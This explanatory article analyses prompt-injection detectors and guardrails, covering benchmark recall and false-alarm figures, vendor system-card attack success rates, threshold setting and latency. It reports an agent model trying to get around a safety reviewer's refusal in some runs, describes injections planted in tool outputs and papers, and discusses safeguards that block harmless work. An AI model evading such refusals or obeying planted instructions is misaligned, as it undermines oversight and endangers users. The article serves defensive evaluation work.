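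This check works best for narrow requests. If the manager had told the assistant to sort out her inbox, many emails would fit the request, including some that only an attacker would want. The check also misses injections that change only what the assistant writes. In early 2025, researchers found academic papers with planted text meant to win favourable reviews from AI reviewers. An agent that follows such text still writes the review the user requested, and it doesn't need a suspicious tool call to do so.

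Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a guardrail called Auto-review that works at this point, although it judges whether a command is safe and not only whether it fits the task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a second model examines certain commands that would run outside the agent's sandbox, the isolated area where it normally works. If this model judges a command unsafe, it blocks the command and tells the agent not to try anything similar. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The developer should therefore check every later command, because an agent may keep trying after a refusal even when no attacker is involved.

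### Testing detectors on an agent's own text

Developers often choose a detector by its score on a public benchmark. Liu tested whether those scores predict how a detector behaves inside an agent, where it screens database records, lists and confirmations instead of ordinary prose.

To count false alarms, Liu needed tool outputs that certainly contained no attack, and generated them from two benchmarks for agents. AgentDojo covers office work, travel, banking and messaging, and τ-bench covers customer service for a retailer and an airline. Both list the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls in the benchmarks' simulated environments, without a language model, and recorded the results. This produced 339 harmless outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks.

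Liu then planted attacks in the data, ran the same calls again, and labelled an output as injected if it differed from its clean version. Searching for the attack text would have missed some injections, because AgentDojo changes the line breaks when it formats an output. The AgentDojo test contained 432 injected outputs and 585 harmless ones. τ-bench has no attacks of its own, so Liu took 62 from another benchmark, InjecAgent, and put them in product names, which a marketplace seller could write. That gave 584 injected outputs. The last test used BIPIA, a benchmark with instructions planted in emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

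The fifteen detectors dated from 2023 to 2026 and had 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Liu measured false alarms at each detector's standard threshold. To measure recall, Liu set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless items, then counted the injections it caught. Liu chose a low rate because an agent reads far more harmless outputs than injected ones. The table shows seven of the detectors and both judges.

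| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | Recall on AgentDojo | Recall on τ-bench | Recall on BIPIA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
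| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | – | – | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | – | – | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs, which would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. The second figure is so much higher because one false alarm is enough to stop a task, and a task has about 3.5 outputs on average. If the false alarms were independent, the share of tasks with at least one would be

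1 − 0.699^3.5 ≈ 0.71

which is close to what Liu found. The flagged outputs contained no instructions at all. In one banking task, the user wants to change a password and pay a bill. The password program returns a short message that the password has been updated, and PIGuard gives this message a score of 1.00, the highest possible.

Scores like this also explain PIGuard's recall of 2.1%. At its standard threshold, PIGuard caught almost three quarters of the AgentDojo injections, but it also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs in the same test. Some harmless outputs scored as high as the attacks, so a threshold high enough to let 99% of the harmless outputs through also let nearly all the injections through.

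The 1% threshold is imprecise because one per cent of 585 outputs is only about six, so a few odd confirmations can move a detector's threshold and change its recall. Liu also chose the threshold on the same harmless outputs used in the test. This favours the detectors, because a company has to choose its threshold in advance.

### Which results carry over

Liu compared the rankings from different tests with Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 when two tests rank the detectors in the same order, −1 when the order is reversed, and close to 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The coefficient was 0.67 for false alarms on AgentDojo and τ-bench, which means that, ignoring ties, the two tests agreed on which detector was better in about 84% of pairs. For recall on the same two benchmarks, it was only 0.28, or agreement on about 64% of pairs. Between BIPIA and AgentDojo it was 0.01, so those two rankings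 were essentially unrelated.

A company can learn something useful about a detector's false alarms by testing it on another agent's tool outputs, but not by testing it on ordinary text. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 66.9% of the harmless tool outputs from τ-bench.

The format of the outputs also affects false-positive rates. AgentDojo labels each value in a record, as in "message: Password updated". When Liu removed the labels, PIGuard's false-positive rate at its standard threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its recall hardly changed. Sheltron accepts a tag that identifies the source of a text. Tagging the τ-bench outputs as tool results, instead of "other", lowered its false-positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%. These changes are easy to make, but they can't make a detector work on text it doesn't suit. Even without the labels, PIGuard caught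 only 3.0% of the AgentDojo injections at a 1% false-positive rate.

### What the training data explains

PIGuard's 95.1% recall on BIPIA is less impressive given its published training data, in which Liu found 1,116 BIPIA inputs. None of the attacks in Liu's main test were among them, so PIGuard hadn't simply memorised the answers. But the same researchers had created both sets of attacks in the same way and planted them in the same kinds of emails and tables. When Liu included the attacks that BIPIA sets aside for training, recall rose only to 97.9%.

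A second comparison shows that a detector can miss attacks it was trained on when they appear inside tool outputs. PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. When Liu put all 62 into τ-bench's product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. Nine attacks are too few for a precise comparison, but if recognising the words were enough, PIGuard should have caught far more of the attacks it was trained on.

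Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks. It was trained on five public datasets of planted instructions, which include instructions inside documents and tool responses. Liu found no attacks from any of the benchmarks in those datasets, and concludes that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training inputs, even if the attacks are new.

The comparisons for PIGuard support this explanation well, but it can't be the whole explanation. Sheltron's developers also trained it on agent data, yet it caught only 20.1% of the AgentDojo injections. Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4%, and its documentation doesn't mention such training. Liu suggests that Prismor had a similar result because AgentDojo's attacks address the model openly, like the direct injections in Prismor's training data, while those in τ-bench's product names do not. So the style of the attack may matter as much as the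 form of the text around it. Only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs have published enough for Liu to examine their training data, and the search found only exact copies.

### Attacks with other goals

All the AgentDojo attacks try to make the agent take an action, such as sending money. BIPIA also contains attacks that make the model do an unrelated, harmless task, and attacks that change how it answers the user. PIGuard caught 93% of the unrelated tasks. No other detector or judge caught more than 39%, and all but one of them caught 20% or less.

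If a detector misses an injected task that is harmless and unrelated, the manager may only get a confusing reply. Missing an injection that changes the answer can be worse, because she may base a decision on the altered answer. The Qwen judge caught only 1% of the attacks that changed the answer to the user's question, but more than 60% of those planted in code. Liu had asked it about actions and told it not to flag ordinary requests between people. A broader question might catch more attacks, but Liu didn't test one, and it would probably cause more false alarms.

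Giving a detector the user's request doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Both judges received the request, but they caught fewer injections than the best classifiers on both agent benchmarks. Liu also gave the request to Sheltron, which has an input that can hold it. Sheltron's recall on AgentDojo at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 20.1% to 9.0%, and at its standard threshold it flagged 69.7% of the harmless τ-bench outputs, up from 4.4%. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, so its training may not have covered such inputs.

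### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Liu's tests used attacks from public benchmarks that didn't adapt to the detector. A real attacker can retry after a failure, or first test attacks on a downloaded copy of the detector. Liu therefore treats the recall figures as upper limits. An attacker who adapts would evade Horizon-Labs more than 17.8% of the time on AgentDojo, though Liu's tests can't measure how much more. This doesn't affect the false-alarm figures, because they come from harmless messages, such as password confirmations, that involve no attacker.

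Results also depend on the attacker. OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, to find prompt injections automatically, and reports that it is highly effective against the models and scenarios it practised on. A fixed set of attacks may not include the ones such an attacker would find, so a developer who tests only with that set can overestimate a model's safety.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

The companies that build the leading models publish their own injection tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a new model. Unlike Liu's tests, which measure whether a detector flags planted text, these measure whether an agent carries out the planted instruction. An agent that doesn't carry it out passes even if nothing flags the text.

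OpenAI uses GPT-Red to attack its newer models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. The September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra lists failure rates of 0.01% and 0.21%. Cross reports that GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI tested in October, failed on 0.01% of direct attacks and 2.87% of indirect ones. Indirect attacks are probably harder to resist because an agent has to use what its tools return to do its job.

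Both companies also use attacks from Gray Swan, a security firm that tests AI systems. The Decoder reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 on the Gray Swan test and in a web browser. VentureBeat reports February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, which are particularly useful because Anthropic ran the same test with and without its additional safeguards.

| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
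|---|---|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks, average | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks, average | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect attacks, average | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts, safeguards on | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
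| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, within 200 attempts, safeguards off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, within 200 attempts, safeguards on | 57.1% |

The number of attempts accounts for part of the spread. If each attack had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed about 3.1% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate of 0.21% in one row is therefore consistent with a much higher rate in another.

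Attempts aren't independent, however. A single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. At that rate, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 86% of the time, yet with 200 attempts the figure was only 78.6%. Attacks evidently almost always failed in some scenarios and succeeded easily in others. A company whose use resembles the scenarios that were easy to attack would be much less safe than the average suggests.

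The safeguards lowered the chance that at least one of 200 attempts would succeed from 78.6% to 57.1%. This comparison understates their effect on a single attack, because the attacker needs only one of the 200 to get through. But the safeguards offer little protection if the operator lets an attacker keep trying.

The setting can matter more than the safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, the same Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts without any safeguards, so a coding agent's result is a poor guide to how well an assistant that clicks through web pages will resist attacks. The browser result for Claude Opus 5 is much better, with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. But even if those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks it will face, the true rate of successful attacks could be as high as about 2.3%, at a 95% confidence level.

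A fair comparison of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra would require the same attacks, the same tools and equivalent safeguards, so the Gray Swan results don't establish that Opus 5 is about four times as resistant. OpenAI's result comes from 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its contests in early 2026, and a different selection could change the figure considerably. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra in its card and Anthropic's comparison of Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 are better guides to progress.

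OpenAI's internal results share a weakness with PIGuard's score on BIPIA. The company used injections from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 and continued the approach with GPT-6 Astra, then tested both models with GPT-Red. The models may have become better at resisting GPT-Red in particular, so attacks from an outside firm are a useful second test. OpenAI has also retired two older injection tests because its recent models pass them almost every time, so readers can't follow progress on a single test across many generations of models.

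OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since these tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, six days after *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed Anthropic's card for its newest model. The sales manager's company still can't work out from newer results how likely a real breach is, because that depends on how often outsiders try and what her assistant can send. The company could learn more by planting harmless test instructions in its own calendar entries and counting how often the detector flags them and how often the assistant follows them.

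## How many false alarms can a blocking check afford?

Researchers usually test detectors on sets in which a large share of the texts are attacks, but almost all the traffic in a live application is harmless. Suppose an assistant receives a million messages a day, 100 of them prompt injections, and its detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The guardrail then blocks 90 attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless messages, so fewer than one in 100 blocked messages is an attack.

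Better recall would hardly change this, because a detector that caught all 100 attacks would still block 9,999 harmless messages. Precision depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate, as the table shows for a recall of 90%.

| False-positive rate | Attacks blocked | Harmless messages blocked | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

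The table is optimistic, because raising the threshold to reduce false positives also lowers recall. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) calls the imbalance between harmless messages and attacks the base-rate problem, and therefore compares detectors at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The paper's own detector caught 65.3% of the injections in its test, while Prompt Guard, an earlier detector from Meta, caught 9.4%. On the million messages, the PromptShield detector would catch about 65 attacks and Prompt Guard about nine, and each would block about 1,000 harmless messages.

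### When one request faces several checks

A message may have to pass separate checks for personal data, toxicity, injection, topic and format, and any of them can stop it. If each of the five wrongly stops 2% of harmless messages, and their errors are independent, the share they stop between them is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096

or 9.6%. Agents have the same problem with a single check, because it runs on every tool output. If a task needs twenty tool outputs and the check wrongly flags 1% of them, it stops 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18% of harmless tasks.

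Both results assume that errors are independent. The true total depends on how much the errors overlap, and lies between 2% and 10% for the five checks and between 1% and 20% for the twenty tool outputs. Real errors tend to cluster because the outputs within one task resemble each other. If errors were independent, PIGuard's false alarms would have stopped about 71% of the AgentDojo tasks, but Liu found 60%. Assuming independence is therefore slightly pessimistic, but useful for planning. To wrongly stop no more than 1% of twenty-output tasks, a developer should look for a false alarm rate of about 0.05% per output.

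A check can have a much higher false alarm rate if it passes suspicious text to a better check instead of blocking it. If the first stage flags 10% of harmless messages and the second wrongly refuses one in 200 of those, the system refuses only 0.05% of harmless messages. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage system of this kind that guards against requests for help with chemical, biological and other weapons. Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of harmless queries, compared with 0.38% for the previous system. For a million harmless messages a day, those rates mean about 500 wrongful refusals instead of 3,800.

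### An F1 above 0.98, and a third of harmless prompts flagged

Anthropic could measure its system on real traffic, but a company choosing a detector often has only a published score. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) shows that such a score may reveal little about false alarms. Shire and Kim tested seven detectors, three of which they trained themselves: a simple model that weighs words and word pairs, and two small language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3. The other four were existing products, two built for prompt injection (ProtectAI v2 and DeBERTa-PI) and two that Shire and Kim class as broader safety models (Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3-1B).

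The main test contained 3,918 prompts similar to the training data, about half of them attacks. Further sets covered disguised attacks, specialist fields such as law and medicine, and unusual formats. One set contained only harmless prompts about security, instructions or how models behave. Shire and Kim took 872 of these from three public collections of conversations and instructions, and wrote the other 600 to resemble attacks as closely as possible.

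| Detector | F1 on the main test | Public harmless prompts flagged | Written harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| Word model | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% |

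DeBERTa-v3 had the best F1, yet it flagged almost a third of the public prompts. The two broader safety models flagged fewer of those prompts but missed more than half of the attacks in the main test.

Shire and Kim then tried every threshold for the three detectors they had trained. No threshold gave an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging at most 10% of the public harmless prompts, which is already a generous limit. With F1 at 0.95 or above, the lowest false-positive rates averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa-v3, 24.1% for the word model and 27.7% for DistilBERT.

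A small adjustment to the threshold would not let the wrongly flagged prompts through, because few scores are borderline. In one training run, DeBERTa-v3 gave 32.1% of all the harmless security prompts a score of 0.9 or more, and 62.8% a score of 0.1 or less. Shire and Kim suspect that the detectors react to vocabulary, and they could check this directly in the word model. In that model, words such as "tool", "internal", "disregard" and "system" count strongly towards an attack, so a request for help in writing instructions that resist hijacking got a score of 0.85. It is still a guess that the two language models make the same mistake for the same reason.

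Further training nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts written in the same style as the training examples, but many remained on public prompts. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless security prompts, written in the same style as their own 600, and retrained the two language models. The share of prompts that DeBERTa-v3 flagged fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the written prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public ones. DistilBERT's share fell from 48.4% to 1.2% on the written prompts and from 46.1% to 39.0% on the public ones. Varying the number of added examples between 100 and 419 made no clear difference. A company that wrote both its training and test examples would have wrongly concluded that it had solved the problem. Shire and Kim did not try adding prompts like those in the public collections, which might have worked better.

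### Why these rates don't describe ordinary traffic

Shire and Kim selected the public prompts by topic, and most people who write to a shop never mention system prompts, so the 31.4% is not an estimate of the share of customers the guardrail would block. DeBERTa-v3 flagged only 1.2% of the ordinary harmless prompts in the main test.

The rate for a particular application depends on its mix of traffic. If 1% of the shop's messages are about security, the two figures combine to

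0.01 × 31.4% + 0.99 × 1.2% ≈ 1.5%

For a chatbot that teaches computer security, where half the messages might be about such topics, the estimate is about 16%. These estimates are rough because a language model wrote the ordinary harmless prompts by paraphrasing public data, and real customers write differently.

A false alarm rate of 1.2% is also a problem when attacks are rare. Shire and Kim calculated DeBERTa-v3's precision, the share of flagged prompts that are attacks. It was 89% with nine harmless prompts per attack, 43% with 99 and 7% with 999. With 9,999 per attack, as in the example of a million messages, it would be below 1%.

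ProtectAI v2's false-alarm rate varies widely between tests. It flagged 8.3% of Shire and Kim's public prompts and 41% of the prompts they wrote themselves. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports a rate of 46% for the detector on harmless prompts that contain words typical of injections, and the detector's rates varied even more in Liu's tests. So no published figure can replace a test on the application's own traffic.

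### Setting the threshold from harmless traffic

A developer can start by collecting a random sample of harmless messages, or harmless tool outputs if the check will screen those. People have to confirm that each one is harmless. If the developer collects only messages that an older filter let through, the sample will leave out the unusual ones that are most likely to cause false alarms.

Next, the check should run on live traffic without acting on what it flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Anthropic's newer system, calls this a shadow deployment. The 0.05% comes from such a run, and the paper describes it as the share of traffic flagged. A few of those flags may have been justified, so the share of harmless messages flagged could be slightly lower.

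A trial can produce no false alarms because the check never receives the content it is meant to screen. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes tests in which two text-only guards blocked none of 300 inputs, harmful or harmless, because the content arrived as images and never reached them. Judged on false alarms alone, both guards would have scored perfectly. The trial should therefore include a few obvious attacks through every route the check is supposed to cover.

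The developer then decides how many false alarms are tolerable, ideally as a number of people. If the shop can handle 100 wrongly blocked customers a day out of a million, the limit is 0.01%. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, describe a way to turn such a limit into a threshold using only harmless examples:

1. Freeze the detector, including any prompt it uses, and score n harmless messages.
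2. For each new message, count how many of the n harmless messages scored at least as high. Call this number k.
3. Block the new message if (k + 1) / (n + 1) is no greater than the limit.

With 999 collected harmless messages and a false alarm limit of 1%, the guardrail blocks a new message only if at most nine of the 999 scored as high as it did or higher. If new harmless messages come from the same mix as the collected ones, the chance of wrongly blocking one is at most 1%, no matter how bad the detector is.

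The formula also determines how many harmless messages the developer needs. Its smallest possible value is 1 / (n + 1), so a limit of 0.01% requires at least 9,999 messages. With fewer, the guardrail would never block anything.

The limit holds on average across samples, so one unlucky sample can exceed it. When Bista and colleagues set a limit of 1% using only 100 harmless emails, the actual rate averaged 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation fell to 0.2 points, and they recommend using at least that many. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a stricter method that keeps an error rate within its limit for all but a small, chosen share of samples. This method typically needs more examples and a more cautious threshold, but it can be worthwhile when a single violation would be very damaging.

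### Reading off recall

Once the threshold is fixed, the developer runs the detector on labelled attacks and measures its recall. If recall is too low, the detector is unsuitable, and relaxing the false-alarm limit only hides this. F1 is a poor basis for choosing the threshold. When Shire and Kim picked the threshold with the best F1 for DeBERTa-v3, five training runs of the same model gave thresholds from 0.01 to 0.904, because F1 was almost the same across that range.

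Bista and colleagues tested their method on legitimate, spam and phishing emails. They asked two general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, for the probability that each email was phishing. The usual approach, choosing a threshold on one set of emails and applying it to another, gave Claude a false-positive rate of 4.0% instead of the intended 1%. The new method lowered that rate to 0.8% but also lowered recall from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o, recall fell from 88.7% to 56.4%, and Bista and colleagues would reject that model for this use.

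GPT-4o did badly partly because it returned only ten different scores, such as 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. When many harmless emails share a score, a threshold must flag all of them or none, so avoiding those false alarms means moving the threshold up to the next score and missing many real attacks. Averaging three answers per email, with some randomness in each, produced 105 different scores and a recall of 73.2%. Both models are now old, but any judge that gives round-number scores will have this problem.

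A detector's scores can also look reliable overall but be badly wrong about attacks. *Confidently Wrong* measured the gap between Prompt Guard 2's scores and the true share of attacks in one test. Across all the texts, the gap was 0.062 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would normally count as good. For the attacks alone it was 0.907, so the detector scored typical attacks as almost certainly harmless. A developer using the score as p in the expected-cost rule should check it separately on attacks.

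### Sampling after the check goes live

After enforcement begins, someone should keep reviewing samples of both blocked and passed messages. The blocked messages show how many alarms are false and whether some groups of customers get more of them than others. The passed messages are needed to estimate how many attacks the check misses.

Misses are much harder to find than false alarms. With a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the guardrail lets through about 990,000 messages a day, ten of them attacks. A reviewer who read a random 1,000 of these each day would find an attack about once every 100 days. It is more productive to sample messages that scored just below the threshold, follow up complaints, and regularly send planted attacks through the system. The random sample still provides fresh harmless examples.

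The threshold also goes out of date when the traffic changes. Bista and colleagues set a 1% limit on false alarms using emails from one public collection, but their detector flagged 2.1% of the harmless emails in another. A new product or a change in a database's format could have the same effect at the shop. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested automatic alarms for such changes on four classifiers. The alarms went off after 91.5% of the changes and in 5.6% of the runs where nothing had changed. An alarm only tells the developer that the old threshold may no longer be valid. The developer needs fresh harmless messages to set a new one, both after a change in traffic and after any update to the detector or its prompt.

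### What no misses in 300 attacks proves

Suppose a detector catches all 300 attacks in a test. Its measured recall is 100%, but it may still miss some attacks in use. If attacks are independent, a detector with a true miss rate of m catches all n attacks with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. For m = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The test therefore rules out only miss rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence.

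By a shortcut called the rule of three, if n tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 / n at 95% confidence. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) gives a slightly lower limit at 90% confidence, 0.76% for no failures in 300 tests. A single failure in the 300 would raise the 95% limit to about 1.6%.

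To show that a detector misses fewer than one attack in 1,000, a company would need to test it on about 3,000 attacks without a miss. The attacks would have to use different tricks, because catching 300 rewordings of one trick is little evidence that the detector would catch any other.

The same rule applies to false alarms. If a detector flags none of 300 harmless messages, its false-positive rate could still be 1%, which is 10,000 wrongly blocked messages a day in the example. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless messages without a false alarm. That is a lot of reading, but the shop receives this many messages in under an hour, whereas it may never collect 3,000 real attacks. This is a practical reason to set the false-positive rate first and then measure recall at that rate.

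### When to accept more false alarms

On hamel.dev, Husain describes teams that treat false alarms as production bugs to keep their guardrails "conservative", meaning that they rarely fire. Anthropic uses the word for nearly the opposite policy. Its *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* calls Claude Fable 5's safeguards "deliberately conservative" because Anthropic tuned them first for robustness, so they sometimes block harmless technical work.

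The harm from a miss explains much of the difference. In the example with a 1% false-positive rate, the guardrail blocks 111 harmless messages for each attack it stops. If a wrongful block costs €5, each stopped attack costs about €555. That is far too much to spend on preventing a rude reply, but it is worth spending to prevent a €10,000 fraud.

This average can mislead because the developer is choosing between thresholds. Suppose a stricter threshold would catch 65 attacks and block 1,000 harmless messages. The looser one catches 25 more attacks but blocks about 9,000 more harmless messages. That is 360 for each additional attack, at a cost of €1,800. If an attack costs the shop €1,000, the looser threshold looks worthwhile on average, but stopping the additional 25 attacks costs more than the damage they would have done.

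A blocking check can also tolerate more false alarms when each one does less harm, as when Fable 5 hands a flagged request to a weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw this happen on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index, while Anthropic had announced a figure of under 5% of sessions. Benchmarks probably contain more technical questions than ordinary use does, which may explain the difference. API users who had not set up the switch to a weaker model got a refusal instead, so the same error rate was much worse for them.

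Husain's advice is compatible with accepting such a rate, because a team can tolerate 1% and still log every false alarm and look for its cause. This works best with simple rules. A developer who finds that the card-number pattern matches tracking numbers can fix the pattern that afternoon. A trained classifier is harder to repair, as Shire and Kim's extra examples showed. Anthropic promised at launch to reduce Fable 5's false alarms, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes the repeated tuning needed to avoid both kinds of error.

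A weak detector can raise more false alarms than even a grave failure would justify. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) combined each of three injection detectors with a slower reviewer, GPT-5.5, which took the uncertain cases. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, each combination had to send over 91.8% of all inputs to the reviewer, and it still blocked 41% to 46% of the harmless ones. A shop's assistant that blocked four in ten harmless messages would be unusable. An ordinary application would see different rates, though, because the researchers had set the reviewer to put avoiding misses far ahead of avoiding false alarms, and 88% of their test inputs were attacks.

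## How do the checks run on live traffic without slowing it?

A text pattern takes less than a millisecond to check a message, while a large judge model can take most of a second. The customer waits for every check that has to finish before the reply appears, and in an agent these waits add up. If a task needs twenty tool outputs, a 750-millisecond (ms) check on each one adds 15 seconds, and a 20 ms check adds 0.4 seconds.

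### Before the model call or alongside it

Suppose the shop's injection detector takes 750 ms to screen each message, and the model takes two seconds to reply. Running the check first makes the customer wait 2.75 seconds. Starting both together cuts the wait to two seconds, because the check finishes while the model is still working.

Pydantic's add-on normally runs an input guardrail before the model call, but one setting makes it run in parallel. When a parallel check blocks a message, the software cancels the model call, but the shop still pays for the tokens the model has already produced. This cost is usually small. If the shop blocks 1% of a million messages a day and a reply costs one cent, it wastes at most €100 a day and saves three quarters of a second on each of the other 990,000 messages.

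Redaction must finish before the model call starts. If the two ran in parallel, the application would already have sent the original prompt to the model, possibly on another company's computers, by the time the check found a card number. Pydantic's software raises an error if a parallel check tries to rewrite the prompt. Fast local checks such as pattern matching should run first anyway, since they add almost no delay.

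A parallel check is also unsafe if the model can act before the check finishes. For example, an attacker's message might lead the assistant to request a refund within half a second. Pydantic's software lets the model write but holds back its tool calls until the check has passed, so the refund would not go out before then. OpenAI's agent kit runs input guardrails in parallel by default, and its documentation warns that the model may already have run tools when a check blocks. A developer who switches from Pydantic's software to OpenAI's could lose this protection without noticing. OpenAI advises running the check first when starting the main agent would be too costly or risky.

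Checks can also run at the same time as each other, so five independent checks of 100 ms each take about 100 ms instead of 500. Redaction is again the exception, because it has to finish first if later checks are to receive the cleaned text. OpenAI's *Quickstart*, the introduction to a separate guardrail library, divides the work in this way. One stage masks personal data before the model call, another detects attempts to get around the model's rules while the call runs, and a last stage checks the output.

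### GLiNER Guard: accuracy against speed

A faster detector shortens the wait wherever it runs. GLiNER Guard, the small model that finds names and addresses, also checks for unsafe content in the same pass through the network. It is an encoder, which processes the whole text at once and scores it against a list of labels. Most large moderation models generate their verdict one token at a time, and each token takes another pass.

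Minko and colleagues compared GLiNER Guard with larger models on five sets of prompts and responses. The table shows the smallest version of GLiNER Guard and two of the larger models. The times are for requests processed one by one on a powerful graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs these models.

| Model | Parameters | Average F1 | F1 on multilingual responses | Time per request |
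|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GLiNER Guard | 145 million | 74.3% | 49.9% | 0.019 s |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 80.9% | 66.1% | 0.744 s |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | 86.4% | 79.2% | 0.051 s |

GLiNER Guard is about 39 times as fast as WildGuard but scores 6.6 points lower. YuFeng-XGuard, the most accurate model in the comparison, takes only 32 ms longer than GLiNER Guard, a delay few customers would notice. YuFeng-XGuard is also slightly larger than WildGuard, so size can't explain why WildGuard is so slow. The reason may be the amount of text each model generates or the software that runs it, but Minko and colleagues don't explain the difference.

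The stronger argument for a small model is that it needs less hardware. A million messages a day is about 12 per second on average. A GPU running GLiNER Guard can check 54 messages per second when it handles one request at a time, compared with 20 for YuFeng-XGuard and 1.3 for WildGuard. The shop would need at least nine GPUs to run WildGuard on all its messages, and more at busy times. Processing requests in groups would raise these rates.

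Grouping requests also makes each one wait longer. Under heavy load, a related version of GLiNER Guard handled 194 requests per second, but half of them took 480 ms or more and one in 100 took at least 900 ms. The 0.019-second figure therefore applies to an idle machine. Minko and colleagues did not test the large moderators under the same load, so the test doesn't show how much those moderators would slow down.

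GLiNER Guard is much better suited to checking prompts than responses. On the English prompts of one test, it scored within 1.3 points of WildGuard, but on multilingual responses it was 16 points behind WildGuard and 29 behind YuFeng-XGuard. It was trained on texts of at most 384 tokens, and Minko and colleagues acknowledge that it is less reliable on long inputs. A shop could use it to screen customers' messages and use a larger model to screen the assistant's responses.

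### What a cascade saves

Suppose the fast check in a cascade takes 20 ms on every request, and the 5% of requests it is uncertain about go on to a slow check that takes 750 ms. The average is

20 + 0.05 × 750 = 57.5 ms

compared with 750 ms if the slow check handled everything. But the average describes nobody's wait. Of every 100 customers, 95 wait 20 ms and five wait 770 ms, which is 20 ms longer than they would have waited without the fast check. A company that promises a reply time for 99% of requests gains nothing from the cascade. In an agent, slow cases are hard to avoid. With twenty tool outputs and independent escalations, 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% of tasks include at least one slow check.

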